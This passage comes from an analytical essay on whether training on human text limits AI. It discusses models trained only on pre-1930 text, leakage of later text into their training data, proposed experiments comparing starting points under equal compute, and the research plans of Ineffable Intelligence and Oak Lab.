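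| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 53.3% | 0.9% |

The science questions are multiple-choice, and guessing would score around 25%. Qwen3-4B, a modern model smaller than two of the models in the table, scored 77.4%. The scores in the last two columns use the more lenient of two marking schemes, and those for the three largest models come from versions tuned to answer questions.

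Michael Hla, an independent researcher, created GPT-1900 in a project called Machina Mirabilis. He described to the model phenomena that physicists could already observe in 1900, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. 张 reports that it mostly imitated the language of old physics without understanding how the phenomena were related.

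Even the remark about pulses is hard to score, because the reader knows which answer turned out to be right. A fairer test would ask the model to choose its own best idea. It would also include false leads such as N-rays, a supposed new radiation that a French physicist reported in 1903, because a model that proposed a revolutionary theory for every anomaly would occasionally be right.

The largest model, talkie, learned from 260 billion tokens. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tested whether versions of it could learn Python from a few examples in the prompt. Python was invented about 60 years after the models' training text ends. With 100 tries per problem, the models solved only a small share. Every correct program was a single line or a small change to an example. In one case, the model turned an encoding function into a decoding function by replacing a plus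 sign with a minus sign. Results are improving slowly as the models get larger.

They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but on web pages. It did better than talkie on average, and removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The twin would be a valuable control for Hassabis's test. If a model of this size can't derive Mercury's orbit even after reading about relativity, we can't learn anything about the effect of old concepts from talkie's failure to do so.

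### Why a failure would prove little

These models are tiny by current standards. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so talkie used about 2 × 10²² operations. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from 2024, used about 35 times as many. Old text also contains many scanning errors. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on the output of conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

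By one estimate, researchers could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical English, enough to train a model comparable to the original ChatGPT. No model of that strength has proved a famous conjecture, so there may never be enough old text to train a model with a plausible chance of passing the test. Smaller languages have even less text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) assembled 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918. Its rule of thumb is about 100,000 parameters per million words, so the whole collection is enough for a model with only about 310 million parameters. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a similar project in Classical Chinese.

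The language of the training text matters for this discovery, because Einstein worked mainly from German sources and the mathematics he needed had appeared largely in German and French. TypewriterLM and talkie were trained on English text. Scientific papers from the Royal Society make up 0.13% of TypewriterLM's text.

Text from after the cutoff that leaks into the training data is a problem in the other direction. Talkie, for example, has information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia and the 1964 Civil Rights Act, to long-running publications that the library had dated by their first year. This mistake is worrying for the test because scientific journals are also long-running publications, and one misdated volume could contain the answer. The low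 leakage figures for the weaker models aren't very reassuring, because a model that can recall almost nothing would show little leakage even if its training data contained later text.

Modern ideas can also enter after pretraining. Levine and colleagues used Claude to grade talkie's conversation, and after this training an earlier version spoke in lists, like a web article. Luo and colleagues instead limited each of their model's example answers to words from its historical source passage, plus a few grammatical words. Reinforcement learning for physics would likewise need rewards based on pre-1911 measurements rather than on the verdicts of a judge trained on relativity.

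A clean success would still be strong evidence against the claim that human text limits a model to the writers' concepts. A failure would be weak evidence for that claim, because it could have too many other explanations. The test also can't compare the two starting points, because an agent that starts with random weights hasn't been trained on any text.

### Equal budgets from three starting points

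To compare the two views directly, researchers would train three copies of the same network with the same reinforcement learning algorithm in the same environments. One would start from random weights, one from pretraining on program-generated data, and one from pretraining on human text. Each would get the same total computation, so pretraining would leave less for learning from reward. Researchers would then plot each copy's success rate on unfamiliar tasks against total computation.

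Supporters of pretraining would expect the text-trained agent to lead at any affordable budget. If Patel is right that human data eventually stops helping much, the other agents could catch up but would not necessarily overtake it by a wide margin. If human text does lasting damage, as Han and colleagues suspect, at least one of the other agents should overtake the text-trained agent as the budget grows and stay ahead.

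The following success rates are invented to show why the crossing matters:

| Total computation (arbitrary units) | Random weights | Artificial data first | Human text first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 4% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 22% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 35% | 58% | 70% |
| 100,000 | 78% | 81% | 74% |

Researchers who stopped at 1,000 units would report that pretraining on text was better, by 61% to 3%. If we draw straight lines between the last two rows, with computation on a logarithmic scale, the agent trained first on artificial data overtakes the text-trained agent at about 43,000 units, and the agent that started from random weights does so at about 79,000.

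The early scores measure the pretrained agent's head start, which nobody disputes. If the agent with random weights later overtook the pretrained agent, that would show that pretraining also had a lasting disadvantage. Rapid improvement alone wouldn't show this, because the agent with random weights could also level off at 74%. In that case, human text would have saved computation and done no harm.

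Even a crossing wouldn't settle which approach reaches AGI first, because the answer depends on the success rate required. If an agent counts as general when it succeeds at 70% of the tasks, the text-trained agent reaches that level at 10,000 units, long before the others, and only later falls behind. If the threshold is 80%, the agent trained on artificial data reaches it first, at about 90,000 units, and the text-trained agent hasn't reached it by the end. Patel has already accepted that a method with no initial knowledge will "probably" win eventually, so a late crossing wouldn't refute him.

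No existing experiment includes every part of this design. The human-trained network that AlphaGo Zero overtook was not trained with reinforcement learning. In 9×9 Go, the agents that started with imitation had to stay close to human play. The experiments on language-model checkpoints never started reinforcement learning from random weights. Training language models on artificial data first has improved them slightly, but those models were then trained on human text.

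The choice of environment could decide the result in advance. If instructions are in English, the text-trained agent has an advantage that has little to do with intelligence, while it would have almost no advantage in Go. A better environment would be simulated worlds with invented physical laws, where agents run experiments and earn reward for predicting the outcome of new ones. The agent's training text would not describe those laws, and its ideas about ordinary physics would sometimes mislead it.

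Researchers would also have to tune each agent separately, since developers have spent years adjusting networks and optimisers to suit text. They should run the text-trained agent with and without a penalty for drifting from its base model, because otherwise a critic could mistake a fault of the penalty for a fault of pretraining. They should also repeat the whole comparison at several network sizes, because if the crossing moved to much larger budgets as the networks grew, it might never matter in practice.

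### Adding continual learning to an existing model

Javed's claim that existing models can't simply adopt his algorithms is also easy to test in principle. One group would take a finished language model and try to learn a step size for each of its weights during a short extra stage of training. A second group would train a new model of the same size on the same text, learning the step sizes from the beginning. A third would freeze the original model's weights and let the model save notes.

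All three would then work through the same stream of tasks for months. Researchers would periodically measure how quickly each model learned something new and how much it had forgotten. Javed expects the second model to clearly outperform the other two. Patel guesses that some fairly simple addition could supply continual learning, which implies that the first model would do nearly as well as the second.

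Some of the tasks should resemble Javed's example of people relearning to walk, for whom advice isn't enough. Researchers could swap the meanings of several commands in software that the model has used throughout training, and explain the change in a note on the first day. If the model is faster and more accurate a hundred days later than it was just after reading the note, it has learned something from practice.

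The stream of tasks would have to be long, because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that small models lost plasticity only after billions of tokens. In a test with eight or ten tasks, every method could look successful. The retrofit would also need as much engineering effort as the new model, because a poorly built one would fail even if retrofitting can work.

This experiment would separate objections to current weights from objections to training on human text, which critics often make together. If the second model performed best, companies might have to replace their current weights, but the replacement would also have learned from human text. Testing the objection to human text would require a fourth model, built with Javed's algorithms and trained without any human writing.

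### Ineffable Intelligence

Two new companies are trying to build an alternative to starting from pretrained language models. David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*). It was Europe's largest seed round ever. Three of the cofounders the company later hired had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, the StarCraft program that was much weaker when trained without human games.

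In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, two of the company's investors, describe its plan for a "superlearner" that would discover everything through its own experience, from basic motor skills to new science, with "no pre-training" and no imitation. This is more radical than the position in Silver's paper with Sutton, which discussed building on existing foundations.

Most of AlphaGo Zero's gain in Elo rating, from about 3,700 to over 5,000, came from improvements other than the removal of human data. AlphaGo Master had already closed most of that gap while still starting from human games. Huang and Lin, who cite AlphaGo Zero as a precedent, therefore give the removal of human data too much credit for the gain.

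The plan also depends on what the investors call "a world built to teach it", so Javed's objection to human-made simulators applies here too. If engineers use language models to write the code, as most programmers now do, human text will have shaped the superlearner indirectly. Outsiders would need to inspect the environments as well as the initial weights to know how much the agent had discovered for itself.

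Kahn and the investors report funding, people and plans, but no experimental results. A good early result would be a system that starts from random weights and learns to prove Olympiad-level theorems in the proof checker Lean. Patel says nobody could train a model to do this without a prior from human data, so such a system would contradict him. The researchers would have to publish which definitions and lemmas they supplied, since Lean's library contains much human mathematics. A stronger result would be a single agent that learned several very different skills and used them in a world it hadn't trained in.

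If Ineffable spends its funding and still has a separate agent for each game, that would be evidence against Silver's approach, though the approach would still have succeeded at Go. If the company started using pretrained models, that would also be evidence against it, although the company might do this to satisfy customers rather than because its research had failed.

### Oak Lab and the OaK architecture

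Sutton and Javed's Oak Lab, which launched in July 2026, is less opposed to pretraining than Ineffable is. Oak Lab aims to build an agent that keeps learning and forms its own abstractions.

In Sutton's OaK design, an option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as walking until you reach a door. The agent learns an option for bringing about each promising feature of its experience, which might include being next to an open door. It then learns a model of each option, which predicts where the agent will end up and how much reward it will collect on the way. It can use these models to plan in large steps:

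value now = the largest, over all options, of (reward along the way + expected value at the end)

The agent keeps the features that prove useful in planning, builds more abstract ones from them, and replaces the others. Every part of this cycle has to keep learning without destroying the rest, which is why Sutton told Sequoia Capital that continual deep learning is almost the most important step. It is the second of 12 steps in the research plan he published in 2022, and most of the steps about abstraction come later.

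Sutton and Javed's long-term target is a trillion-parameter mind that runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Javed says this is impossible with current memory technology but could be feasible in five to ten years. Sutton reasons that if computing efficiency doubles every 18 months, it will improve about a hundredfold in ten years, so a 2,000-watt version should be possible today. Meeting this engineering target would show that the algorithms were efficient, but it wouldn't show that human text was harmful.

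A near-term test is whether a network can learn from one continuous stream for months, keep its old skills, and beat a frozen language model that uses notes at the same work. Evidence for Sutton's larger claim would be an agent that invents its own options and plans better with them than with options its designers chose. If continual learning works but agents never invent such options, Oak Lab will have solved a problem that language model developers also want to solve, and those developers will probably copy the solution.

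A language model that updated its weights for each user over a year without losing old skills would count against Javed's view that companies have to start again, but not against Sutton's view that continual learning is necessary.

### Results that both sides could claim

Ineffable's $1.1 billion is probably enough to make a failure in Lean or simulated worlds informative, but not to match what companies have invested in language models, so the comparison is uneven. Javed also expects the new methods to perform worse at first. He may well be right, but then several years of disappointing results would fit both views. He and Sutton could make their claim easier to test by naming a task and a date by which they expect their agent to catch up on it.

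Secrecy also makes the successes of language models hard to interpret. A much smaller experiment with published data and code could reveal more about starting points than another famous theorem proved by a model whose details are undisclosed.

Differing definitions could also keep the two sides from agreeing on what a result shows. Suppose a company pretrains a model on human text, adds a way for its weights to keep learning, and reaches AGI in 2030. Patel could say that pretraining was a good starting point. Sutton could say that the system became intelligent only when it began to learn from experience, and Javed could point out that he never objected to pretraining. Someone who defines a "dead end" as an approach that other approaches eventually replace could wait for the next system and then claim to have been right.

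The three-way comparison avoids most of these problems if the researchers choose the tasks, the success rate that counts as general, and the largest budget before they begin. The two sides would also have to agree on those choices, which may be harder than running the experiment. Sutton would want tasks in a world where the agent has to discover what its actions do, while Karpathy would want tasks closer to an accountant's job.
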